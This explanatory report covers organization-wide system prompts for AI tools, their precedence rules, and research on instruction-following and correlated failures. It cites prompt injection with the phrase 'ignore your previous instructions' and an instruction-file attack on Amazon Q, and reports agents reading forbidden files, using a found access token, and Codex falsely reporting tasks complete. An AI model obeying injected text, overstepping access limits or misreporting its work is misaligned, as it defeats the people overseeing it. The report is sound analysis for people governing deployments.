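# Standardized system prompts as an organizational control and a single point of failure

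## What a shared system prompt is and how it reaches each team

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions on how to behave that an AI model receives before a conversation or task. When an employee asks a chat assistant a question, the answer depends on both the question and the system prompt, which the employee usually never sees. Many organizations now write one set of standing instructions for all their teams and distribute it from a single source. This shared prompt may be the whole system prompt or, more often, a few paragraphs of it. A leader can change how the AI behaves for every team with one edit. But a careless edit or a sentence inserted by an outsider also affects every team at once, and a change to the underlying model can too.

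Most system prompts are closer to an operating manual than to a statement of principles. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) examines 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. Prompts for chat assistants averaged about 5,600 words and those for coding tools about 3,900. Roughly 58% of the classifiable words dealt with tools and procedures, and about 5% with safety policy. These figures are rough because most of the texts are leaks or reconstructions and the automatic classification got only 35 of 48 test passages right, but the gap between 58% and 5% is wide enough to remain despite considerable error.

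Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the core prompt for its own apps, so anyone can read a real one. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) begins with the model's name and a list of the company's products. Other passages give narrower instructions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Willison (2026) compared the prompts for two successive models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic had added a long passage against reproducing lyrics and an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward".

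### The layers a model reads

The vendor's text is the first of several. An organization may add its own, a project may have a file of conventions, and an individual may have saved preferences. Each text is an instruction layer, and the software combines them into the one long text that the model reads. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) describes a chain of command in which the model's developer has the most authority, followed by the organization deploying it and then the user. *Position is Power* (2025) likens the arrangement to a supply chain, and adds that people at one point in the chain often cannot see what those at another have written.

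Coding tools have even more layers. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six sources of instructions for such a tool: the platform's defaults, the system prompt itself, descriptions of tools, descriptions of reusable skills, project files and the user's request. Platform developers, tool authors, project maintainers and users write these separately, and perhaps no one reads the combined result.

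Many coding assistants are agents, meaning models that act through tools, for example by editing files or running commands. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a model without tools can only respond with text. A sentence in a shared prompt that would only change the wording of a chat answer can therefore change what an agent does to a company's files.

An agent also reads a lot of text that nobody meant as an instruction, such as web pages, source code and error messages. Prompt injection happens when the model treats text from an unauthorized source as an instruction. The standard example is a web page containing the words "ignore your previous instructions". *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) explains that vendors train their models to resist this by ranking instructions from the system prompt and the user above anything a tool returns. But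 the ranking depends on where the text arrives, so if an attacker gets a sentence into the instructions themselves, as one did with Amazon's coding assistant Q, the model gives it the same priority as a legitimate instruction.

### One sentence, from the text box to the model

Suppose an administrator wants every AI tool in the company to write formally and chooses the instruction "Always respond in formal English." How that instruction reaches each tool depends on the product.

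In Claude's chat apps, the administrator must be an owner on a Team or Enterprise plan. According to Anthropic's *Set organization instructions*, the owner types the sentence into a text box that holds up to 3,000 characters and saves it. The change can take up to an hour to reach all of Claude's products. Anthropic's software then includes the sentence with every message anyone in the organization sends. Only owners can view or edit the text, so an employee who notices that Claude has become stiffer has no direct way to find out why.

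Three thousand characters is about 500 words of English, far shorter than the vendor's own prompt. For five Claude models, Patsakis and colleagues found that the published prompts averaged about 3,000 words and leaked versions about 20,000. The company's instructions become a small part of a text that Anthropic mostly wrote and can revise at any time.

GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, works in a similar way for administrators. An organization owner enters the instructions on the settings page and clicks save, and GitHub states that they take effect immediately. GitHub introduced the feature for chat in April 2025. In November 2025, GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports organization custom instructions* announced that the feature also covered an agent that works in the background. The feature became generally available in April 2026, and GitHub's *Copilot organization custom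 instructions are generally available* lists chat on GitHub's website, code review and the agent as the three features that now use the instructions.

That leaves out code editors, where many programmers use Copilot. GitHub's *Support for different types of custom instructions* lists no organization instructions for any editor or for Copilot's command-line tool, but Microsoft's training page *Customize GitHub Copilot responses using instruction files* includes them in its description of Visual Studio Code. An administrator who needs the sentence to apply there would have to test whether it does. The promise that one edit reaches every team holds only for teams using a feature that loads the text.

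Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads shared instructions from files named CLAUDE.md rather than from a dedicated text box. An organization can place one of these files at a fixed location on each developer's machine, such as the folder /etc/claude-code on Linux. According to Anthropic, the IT department writes the file and distributes it with the tools it already uses to configure computers. Alternatively, an administrator can put the same text in the organization's managed settings, which Anthropic's servers can deliver. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* states that each copy of Claude Code fetches new settings when it next starts or at an hourly check.

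Either route can leave a session with outdated instructions or without the organization's instructions. Claude Code reads its instruction files when a session starts, so a session already open can keep using the old wording. If a machine cannot reach Anthropic's servers, it normally continues with the last settings it fetched, or without them if it has never fetched any, unless the organization or Anthropic has made the fetch compulsory. Developers can exclude other CLAUDE.md files but not the organization's, although Anthropic notes that a session started with all CLAUDE.md loading turned off skips that one too.

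Claude Code delivers the contents of CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, so the file is not technically part of the system prompt. It is still a system prompt in the broader sense, because it is standing text that the organization puts before the task to direct the model.

### When the company and the employee disagree

Suppose one employee has saved the personal instruction "Use a casual tone." The model receives both instructions but cannot follow both. The vendors' documentation implies the following outcome for each product.

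| Product | Documented order | Tone of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chat apps | Organization above individual | Formal |
| Copilot Chat on GitHub's website | Personal first, then repository, organization last | Casual |
| Copilot code review and agent | Repository above organization; no personal layer | Formal, unless a repository file differs |
| Claude Code | All files joined, no fixed winner | Either |

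The Claude row comes almost directly from Anthropic, which uses this conflict as its example. The employee's other preferences still apply wherever the organization's text does not address them, so someone who has asked for short answers gets short answers in formal English.

GitHub uses the opposite order. Its 2025 documentation gave personal instructions the highest priority, according to a copy of the page, and the current version keeps that order. In the middle are instructions for the repository, the shared folder that holds one project's code and its instruction files. For Copilot's command-line tool, however, GitHub defines no general order between personal and repository files and only advises people to avoid conflicts.

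In Claude Code's documentation, Anthropic does not guarantee how Claude will resolve conflicts between files. The organization's file comes first in the text, then the personal file, then the project's, and a later file does not cancel an earlier one. Anthropic writes that Claude "uses judgment" to reconcile conflicting files, but warns elsewhere that the model may pick one arbitrarily.

The two clear rankings probably reflect different ideas of what the organization's text is for. GitHub calls it a set of "default instructions" in its announcements, and in most software a default applies until someone closer to the work changes it. Anthropic recommends its version for uses that include compliance guidance, which only makes sense if employees cannot override it. If a company pastes the same sentence into both products, it works as a policy in Claude but only as a suggestion in Copilot Chat,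 where a contrary personal instruction ranks higher. This hardly matters for tone, but it matters a good deal for a sentence such as "Don't include customer names in responses". If the company's sentence is itself a mistake, Copilot's ranking is better because users can write a personal instruction to get around it. Claude users can neither override the sentence nor read it.

None of these rankings guarantees that the model will follow the higher-ranked instruction. Anthropic acknowledges that its own ordering "relies on prompt-level instructions", meaning that the model relies on further text to determine which text to prefer. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this mechanism in its experiments. Each instruction has a number, and a sentence at the top instructs the model to follow the lower number when two instructions conflict. Models usually follow such sentences,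 but not always.

### Sharing a prompt, a model and the software

Teams that share a prompt often also share the model that processes it and the software that delivers it. The three are easy to confuse because they tend to come together in one product, but different people control them, and each can change without the others changing.

Teams can use the same model with entirely different system prompts. Anthropic sells access to its models through its apps and through a programming interface, and its *System prompts* states that updates to the apps' prompt do not apply to the interface. A bank that builds its own assistant on that interface may therefore run the same model as the apps under different instructions. Teams can also give the same instructions to different models, because coding tools from several vendors, including Claude Code and Copilot's agent, can read a project instruction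 file called AGENTS.md.

The software around the model, which engineers call a harness, collects the layers, joins them, passes them to the model and carries out the model's actions. A shared prompt reaches the model only if the harness loads it. Anthropic records that before version 2.1.281 of Claude Code, some sessions, including those running through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, ignored AGENTS.md files. Two teams with the same file and the same model could therefore get different behavior because one had not updated Claude Code.

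The software around the model can also apply rules of its own, called enforced settings, whatever the model decides. For example, an administrator can block Claude Code from reading certain files. Anthropic's *Managed settings* explains that such values override a developer's own, with a few exceptions where a stricter personal value still counts. For anything that absolutely must not happen, Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) calls an instruction "the wrong tool" and recommends enforcement by the software. "Never read the file of passwords" can be an enforced setting, but "Always respond in formal English" hardly could, since a program cannot easily check for formality. Like shared prompts, enforced settings often come from a central source, so a mistake in one can reach every team.

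If every team's assistant switched from formal English to chatty answers one morning, an administrator might have deleted the instruction to write formally, the vendor might have replaced the model with one that writes less formally under the same instruction, or a software update might have stopped loading the organization's text. Employees would see the same chatty answers in each case, but the repair would differ. The administrator can restore a deleted instruction in a minute, though the change can take up to an hour to spread. Only the vendor can correct the software, and going back to the old model is possible only while the vendor still offers it.

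## Why organizations standardize instructions, and how reliably models follow them

Organizations standardize prompts mostly to get consistent results, as they do with written procedures. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, argues in its public handbook page *Prompts are Process* that a prompt is itself a process. Companies already use that word for instructions that people follow repeatedly to get a consistent result, and a prompt gives an AI instructions for work a person would otherwise do. GitLab applies this both to prompts an employee pastes from a private note and to those an agent runs unattended. It concludes that any prompt in wide use needs an owner who answers for it, and that everyone in a role should work from the same version.

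GitLab's main example is a vice president of sales who wants the sales team to assess potential customers differently and ask them new questions. If each salesperson prepares for calls with a personal prompt, the vice president announces the change and nothing happens, because "there is no single thing to change". If the department shares one prompt, its maintainer edits the text, a colleague reviews the edit, and every salesperson gets the new behavior the next time they prepare for a call. GitLab argues that a leader who cannot change how a department works by changing a process has lost control of its strategy.

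Who owns a prompt depends on whom it serves. A repository's maintainers own the instructions for working on it. A department's executive owns the department's prompts and relies on an "AI Transformation Owner" inside the department to keep them up to date. A suitable central team owns prompts that help the whole company, such as one for summarizing meetings. A prompt that would be useful to people who never touch a repository should not be stored in it, even if the prompt's author works there.

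Software supports these three scopes unevenly. In a repository, the tools that store the code also record every change to the instructions and route it to a reviewer. GitLab's *Governance posture* warns that Claude has no equivalent for departments, because a company can't share a saved prompt with sales alone, only with the whole organization or not at all. A departmental boundary therefore holds only as long as the owner maintains it. Glean, a workplace assistant that GitLab also uses, can restrict a shared agent to one department.

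Under GitLab's "guided creation" policy, anyone can write a prompt for their own work and pass it to a colleague, but it becomes the official version only after an owner reviews and adopts it. Prompts that involve sensitive data or commitments to customers get a heavier review. GitLab places this policy between two alternatives it rejected. In one, a central team builds every prompt and everyone else only uses them. In the other, anything an employee builds is available to the whole company by default.

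Assigning an owner to a shared prompt helps changes spread faster but can slow the decision to make them, which matters in a field that changes every month. GitLab disputes that ownership is bureaucratic, arguing that without owners, every change in how people work requires a hundred uncoordinated edits, while with an owner "a single change at the source updates every user instantly". But a salesperson who spots a fault in a personal prompt can fix it in a minute, whereas fixing the shared one requires persuading its maintainer. GitLab reduces this problem by letting people keep personal versions, but then an edit at the source no longer reaches everybody.

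The sales example also assumes that when the text changes, the model's behavior changes with it. GitLab offers no measurements of this.

### Guidance and enforcement

Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md files, which Anthropic describes as "context, not enforced configuration". If a company wants its coding agents never to read secrets.txt, a file of passwords, an administrator can write this rule as an instruction or as an enforced setting.

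An organization's CLAUDE.md might contain the instruction "Never read secrets.txt." A developer then asks the agent to find out why a program cannot log in to its database. A wrong password is a likely cause, and opening secrets.txt is the quickest way to check. The model produces its next action from everything it has read, including the rule and a task that gives it a reason to break the rule. It will usually leave the file alone and ask the developer. If it does produce a command to open the file, the instruction does not stop the software from running that command.

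When enforced as a setting, the rule is an entry in a list called permissions.deny. The model can still request to open the file, but Claude Code checks the request against the list and refuses it. This works even if the model lost track of the rule, misinterpreted it or followed an injected instruction.

A deny rule covers only what it lists. A written instruction such as "Never read secrets.txt" applies to every route to the file, including those the administrator never thought of, but the model may ignore it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects user reports of both problems. Claude Code read files in a forbidden folder through a tool that the deny rule did not cover, and it saved changes to a project's history despite a CLAUDE.md rule against it.

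The same uncertainty applies to system prompts in general. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that models learn to put the system prompt first from examples in training, rather than being programmed to do so. They therefore have, at best, a strong tendency to follow it.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tried to compare written rules directly with a gate, a simple filter with no AI in it that blocks forbidden requests. Three coding agents worked on small programming tasks that contained temptations, such as a shortcut that would destroy data. Some runs included a 278-word rules file. Agents attempted something forbidden in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate stopped every attempt. Without the gate, and with a neutral text in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached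 the service in 7 of 45 runs.

Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the experiment never tested the rules file on those requests without the gate, so it cannot show how many the file alone would have prevented. Results for one agent, OpenCode, hint that it would have prevented some. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository. With the file, it tried only once in five runs, and the gate blocked that attempt.

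Other evidence suggests that enforcement helps most with procedural rules. *ZORO* (2026) describes a system that expands on a project's written rules and checks that the agent follows them. For rules about what an agent must do while working, such as asking for confirmation before a destructive action, compliance rose from 35% to 87%. For rules about how the code should look, it rose only from 59% to 75%, perhaps because agents can pick up style from existing code.

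### When the user asks for something else

Many of an organization's rules matter only when an employee wants something they forbid. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) built 499 scenarios in which the system prompt and the user conflict. In one, the system prompt forbids the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". The researchers ran each scenario five times on 32 model configurations.

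On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored 98.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1%, while Qwen 3 235B, a model with downloadable weights, scored 60.4%. The average was 96.6% in comparison scenarios without a conflict, so the conflict caused most of the failures. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and the top scores would probably be higher today. But a company that chooses a cheap model to save money may get one that follows its system prompt less reliably.

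Compliance depended on the kind of rule almost as much as on the model. Models stayed within permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time and followed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time. They followed a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time, making it one of the least reliable instructions in the test, even though it is among the simplest to state.

When McCauley and colleagues made the wording firmer by adding clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, average compliance in a matched set of scenarios rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. Compliance rose most for weak models such as Qwen 3 235B, which went from 33.1% to 70.6%.

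But wording that sounds stricter can backfire. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) varied both the phrasing of a rule and what the agent learned about the penalty for breaking it. When the rule was phrased as a command, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed it 100% of the time. Compliance fell to 34% when the text mentioned a low penalty and returned to 100% with heavy enforcement. The paper compares this to Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's finding that parents collected their children late more often after day-care centers introduced a small fine, apparently because the fine made lateness something they could pay for. Some other models hardly reacted to penalties, so the same sentence about a penalty in a shared prompt could weaken a rule for one team and change nothing for a team using a different model.

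Some models don't give the system prompt priority over the user. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over formatting and style, and found that some favored the system prompt, some favored the user, and some favored neither. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, usually followed the user. The researchers could predict from its internal activity which instruction it would follow. By altering that activity on four of the conflicts, they raised the rate at which it followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%.

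Even when instructions don't conflict, it is hard to get a model to follow rules about manner. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared the system prompt of an AI agent that helped people reflect with how the agent behaved. Changing countable rules, such as length limits, changed what the agent did, but rules about its manner, such as an instruction to challenge people, had little or no effect. The agent validated what participants said in 84% of its turns when the prompt mildly cautioned against it, and in 52% when the wording was stronger, though the participants were different too. Anthropic's advice on writing CLAUDE.md files fits this pattern. It recommends "Use 2-space indentation" over "Format code properly" because someone can verify the first. GitLab's vice president would probably find it easier to add three questions to every call brief than to change the tone of the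 conversation.

Sometimes a rule fails because the model never reads it. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on open-source projects that restrict contributions from AI. Where the rules required an agent to withhold its contribution or leave a step to a human, no agent did so unaided. But the agents had opened the file containing the policy in only 12 of 347 runs. This is an argument for shared prompts, which the software loads automatically.

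### When instructions multiply

A company's sentence always shares the prompt with other instructions, and models follow instructions less well as the number grows. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while obeying between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule, and an essay passed only if it broke none.

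| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

The format of the rules (bullet points, prose or a table) made little difference, except that Gemini Flash did much worse with prose and tables when given 40 or more rules. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5.

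The drop in the pass rate overstates the decline for any single rule, because breaking one rule fails the whole answer. If Sonnet 5's lapses were independent, a 94% pass rate with 10 rules would mean that it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time, and a 24% pass rate with 40 rules would mean about 96.5%. If it had followed each rule as reliably with 40 rules as with 10, it would have passed 77% of the time, so the extra rules made it worse at following each one. Following a rule 96.5% of the time is good enough for tone. But at a company whose employees ask 10,000 questions a day, that rate means about 350 breaches a day, which is far too many for a rule about customer names.

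Eliav's rules are artificial, but models also score low on tests with realistic ones. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several of these tests, including AgentIF, which uses the long instructions of real agent applications. The best model in that 2025 test fully satisfied fewer than 30% of the instructions. Models have improved. In early 2025, Mu and colleagues saw pass rates approach zero with 20 conditional rules, whereas Sonnet 5 passed three times in four with 20 of Eliav's rules. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

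Mu and colleagues also counted the checkable rules in a collection of real prompts for custom assistants and found an average of 5.1. Current models follow that many rules well. But an organization's rules are only part of the instructions a model receives, and the administrator who writes them may not know how many others apply.

Testing a rule by itself can therefore mislead. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), two models wrote code under a rule limiting the number of characters per line. When that was the only rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 97%. With five other style rules added, the rates fell to 20% and 2%. Both models are long outdated and newer ones would surely do better, but the result is still a reason for administrators to test a new sentence inside the full prompt.

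The effect of file length itself is less clear. Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because longer files "reduce adherence". *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested Claude Code with files of 25 to 500 lines and detected no difference in how well it followed a target instruction. Session length had a larger effect. Each additional function the agent wrote was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of following the instruction, although the decline was uneven. These results are compatible with Eliav's if adherence depends on how many rules apply to the same piece of work. All of Eliav's rules applied to every essay, while most lines in a long project file are irrelevant to the current task.

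### Whether instruction files improve coding agents' work

Following instructions reliably is only useful if the instructions are good. The best evidence on this comes from programming, where tests can show whether an agent's work succeeded. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files. The agents attempted each task with the developers' file, with an AI-generated file, and with no file.

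The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average (p = 0.21), and the generated files lowered it by about 2 points. Both differences could be due to chance. Generated files raised the cost per task by 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%, because the agents ran more tests and read more of the code.

The files did affect what the agents did. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. However, project overviews did not lead agents to the relevant code any faster. This raises doubts about current practice, since *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found project knowledge in 86% of the instruction sets it studied.

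*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result from 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without an AGENTS.md file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without the file and 56.9% with it. The study was small, and Khatri calculated that it would have missed even a 30-point improvement almost half the time. Khatri's examination of the near misses is more informative. The agents mostly knew what they needed to know about the project but made programming mistakes, which no instruction file could have prevented.

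One file in Khatri's study did seem to save time. It included a warning that the project's full set of tests took more than 20 minutes to run, a specific fact that Claude Code would otherwise have had to discover by waiting. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set less often and finished about 23% sooner, although this result is based on only five tasks.

Obeying a rules file can also make an agent's work worse. In Dhuri's experiment, Codex passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' results barely changed. One rule in the file required agents to do exactly what the task specified. Another required them to add idempotency keys, labels that let a server recognize a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. The tasks did not specify these keys, so the two rules conflicted. Three agents left the keys out.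 Codex added them, and its programs failed tests that were not written to handle them. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported the task complete, with all its own tests passing, when the work failed more than half of the hidden tests. Dhuri had not noticed the conflict when writing the file, although it was only 278 words long.

For an organization, these studies support standardizing conventions more than standardizing advice. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) examined 160 rules in projects that use AI code editors and found that compliance with a rule rose by an average of 23 percentage points after developers added it. A company can expect a shared file to help get every team using the same tool or layout, but it has little reason to expect a longer file to help its agents solve more problems.

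### A shared safety document for a team of agents

Shared instructions may do more when several agents work on one job and none sees all of it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favor safety over cost.

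A single agent favored safety much more than a team did. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model, and each programmer was responsible for one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, and with Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower. The programmers kept to their own parts and were less likely than the single agent to test the assembled program, or to fix it when they saw that it was missing patients.

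In one variant, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole program and gave it to every programmer. Across all the models, this raised the share of cases caught by about 15 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised it by about 26 points, and combining the two raised it by about 32. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the specification's effect on its own as modest and inconsistent across models. Only the combination reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent.

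Teams with the document did not test the assembled program more often. Their improvement seems to have come from each programmer making more cautious choices in its own part. Teams with a safety lead were more likely to test the whole program and repair it. GitLab also requires an owner, but for the text of the prompt, whereas the safety lead was responsible for the result.

The same combination worked best when teams built a news recommender that had to trade readership against misinformation, although the gap between teams and single agents was smaller. The study used only Anthropic models. The manager wrote each specification for a particular program after reading the task, which someone writing a company-wide prompt cannot do. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving everyone on a project the same specification than for giving every team in a company the same prompt.

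## How shared instructions turn separate failures into simultaneous ones

Because a shared prompt reaches every team, one bad sentence can harm all of them at once. The total number of failures over a year might still be no higher than if each team wrote its own prompt, and it might well be lower, because a shared prompt usually gets more testing. Engineers call failures "correlated" when they coincide more often than they would by chance, and they use "common cause" for a single fault that makes several systems fail at once.

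### Thirty teams, with and without a common cause

Suppose a company has 30 teams, and each week each team's AI tool has a 2% chance of failing badly, for example by quoting customers the wrong prices. On average, 0.6 tools fail per week (30 × 0.02), whether or not the failures are related.

The correlation between two teams, r, measures how strongly their failures coincide. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal to make AI agents more reliable by having several of them vote, gives the usual formula for two systems that each fail with probability p:

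r = (probability that both fail − p²) / (p(1 − p))

If the two teams' failures are unrelated, r is 0 and both fail in the same week with probability p², or 0.04%. If the teams only ever fail together, r is 1. At r = 0.5, both fail in about 1% of weeks, and when one team fails, the other has a 51% chance of failing in the same week, compared with 2% if their failures are unrelated.

For N teams, the expected number of failures is Np, and the spread around that average depends on r. Each team contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of teams adds r times that amount, so

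variance = Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)

With 30 teams, the last factor is 1 when failures are independent and 30 when they are fully correlated. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, rises from about 0.77 teams to 4.2.

Most companies would fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of each team's 2% weekly risk comes from a common cause, such as a bad edit to the shared prompt, and the other half from the team's own mistakes. All 30 teams then have a 1% chance of failing together each week, or about once every two years. The correlation between any two teams' failures is about 0.5.

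| | Independent | Half the risk shared | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failing teams per week | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation | 0.77 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Weeks with at least one failure | 45% | 27% | 2% |
| Weeks in which all 30 fail | Practically none | 1% | 2% |

The company with fully correlated failures has a 59% chance of going six months without a failure, while the company with independent failures would expect about 16 in that time. A clean record over a few months is therefore weak evidence that a shared prompt is safe.

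Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use the factor 1 + (N − 1)r to calculate how much information ten AI judges provide when choosing the better of two answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation, r, of 0.21. Dividing 10 by the factor gives about 3.5, so statistically the ten judges provided as much information as three or four independent ones. By the same calculation, the 30 teams with half their risk in common are equivalent to about two independent teams.

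A low average correlation can hide a small group of teams that fail together. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable. Suppose five of the 30 teams are sales teams that share a risky prompt and always fail together, while the other 25 fail independently. The average correlation across the company is only about 0.02, yet one edit to the shared prompt can stop the whole sales department.

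### When fewer failures cost more

Standardizing a prompt should also make failures rarer. A company can test one text far more thoroughly than thirty, and an owner like the ones GitLab requires can maintain it. Suppose this work cuts each team's weekly risk of failure from 2% to 0.5%. Expected failures across thirty teams then drop from 0.6 a week to 0.15. If each team's failure costs the company the same amount however many others fail at the same time, the shared prompt cuts the expected loss to a quarter, and the correlation between failures doesn't matter.

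However, the harm often depends on how many teams fail at once. If one team's tool fails, colleagues can take over some of the work and support staff can fix the problem the same day, but if all 30 fail, nobody is free to help. A simple model treats harm as the square of the number of simultaneous failures, so one failure causes 1 unit of harm and 30 cause 900.

The expected cost is then the variance plus the square of the mean. For separate prompts with independent failures, that is 0.59 + 0.36, or about 0.95 units a week. For a shared prompt that makes all the teams fail together, it is 0.5% of 900, or 4.5 units a week. The company pays almost five times as much with the shared prompt, even though each team fails only a quarter as often. The shared prompt would have to fail in only about 0.1% of weeks to match the cost of separate ones.

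The square is an assumption, and it could be too high or too low. A fault in a shared prompt needs only one repair, while thirty faulty prompts need thirty, so for a nuisance such as chatty emails, simultaneous failures may be easier to deal with than scattered ones. For agents that send payments or delete files, the square may be too low, since a company might survive one such accident but not thirty.

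The comparison also assumes that teams with a shared prompt fail together and that teams with separate prompts fail independently. If the correlation under the shared prompt were below about 0.18, the shared prompt would cost less even with the squared cost. If all 30 teams use the same model, their failures may be correlated no matter who writes the prompts. At a correlation of 0.21, the separate prompts would also cost about 4.5 units a week, and the company would have given up a better prompt without reducing the cost. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.21 among AI judges, although errors in comparing two answers are very different from a team's bad week.

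### Losses when nothing breaks

Sharing a source of advice can do harm even without an accident. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

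If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it would usually get the first choice of an independent ranking, and the first choices of two independent rankings can be better together than the top two on one ranking. Each firm still does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and both can end up with worse hires on average than if they had relied on people.

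Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen when two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on that list. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking. Many standard models of ranking meet both conditions, but in one well-known model sharing makes no difference. If the algorithm is accurate enough, sharing it is better for everyone.

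The losses in their examples are small. With three candidates and one common kind of random error, the total value of the hires is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm. In an example with three firms, each firm's expected result falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later showed in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms choosing selfishly always get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement, as long as the rankings are more likely to be right than wrong about any two candidates. They conclude that monoculture "is not that bad", though losing half the value would still be serious.

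The argument applies to shared prompts only where teams draw on the same pool. If ten sales teams use one prompt to decide which potential customers to call, they will tend to pursue the same companies and overlook the same others. Teams that answer unrelated questions have nothing to compete for. Sharing a prompt also links teams less closely than sharing a ranking, because a model generates each answer anew and may give two teams with the same prompt different lists.

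Because a leader can choose for everyone, they can avoid the trap that catches the two firms, but only if they notice it. A company that tests a shared prompt on one team at a time would see only that the team's choices improved.

### Whether the prompt or the model causes the correlation

Separate prompts are worth maintaining only if they make failures more independent, and that depends on how correlated the failures would be anyway because the teams share a model. Researchers measure this with a method from software engineering. In N-version programming, several people write the same program independently, and a computer takes the majority answer. Voting helps only when the programs fail on different inputs, so the gain from voting shows how independent the failures are. This measurement is useful even though teams in a company don't vote on each other's work.

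Majority voting is very sensitive to correlation between agents' errors. Suppose eleven agents each make an error 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6 times in a million. Under the formula for correlated errors in *The Six Sigma Agent*, a correlation of just 0.01 raises this to about 500 in a million. The formula contradicts the paper's statement that its design could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. The paper recommends varying the system prompts to reduce correlation.

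*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the standard test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random tests, and 23 of the versions passed more than 99.9% of them. Two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent.

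All the students worked from the same written specification, the closest thing in the experiment to a shared prompt, but Knight and Leveson did not think it caused the common faults. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. These were misunderstandings of mathematics that the students brought to the task. Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

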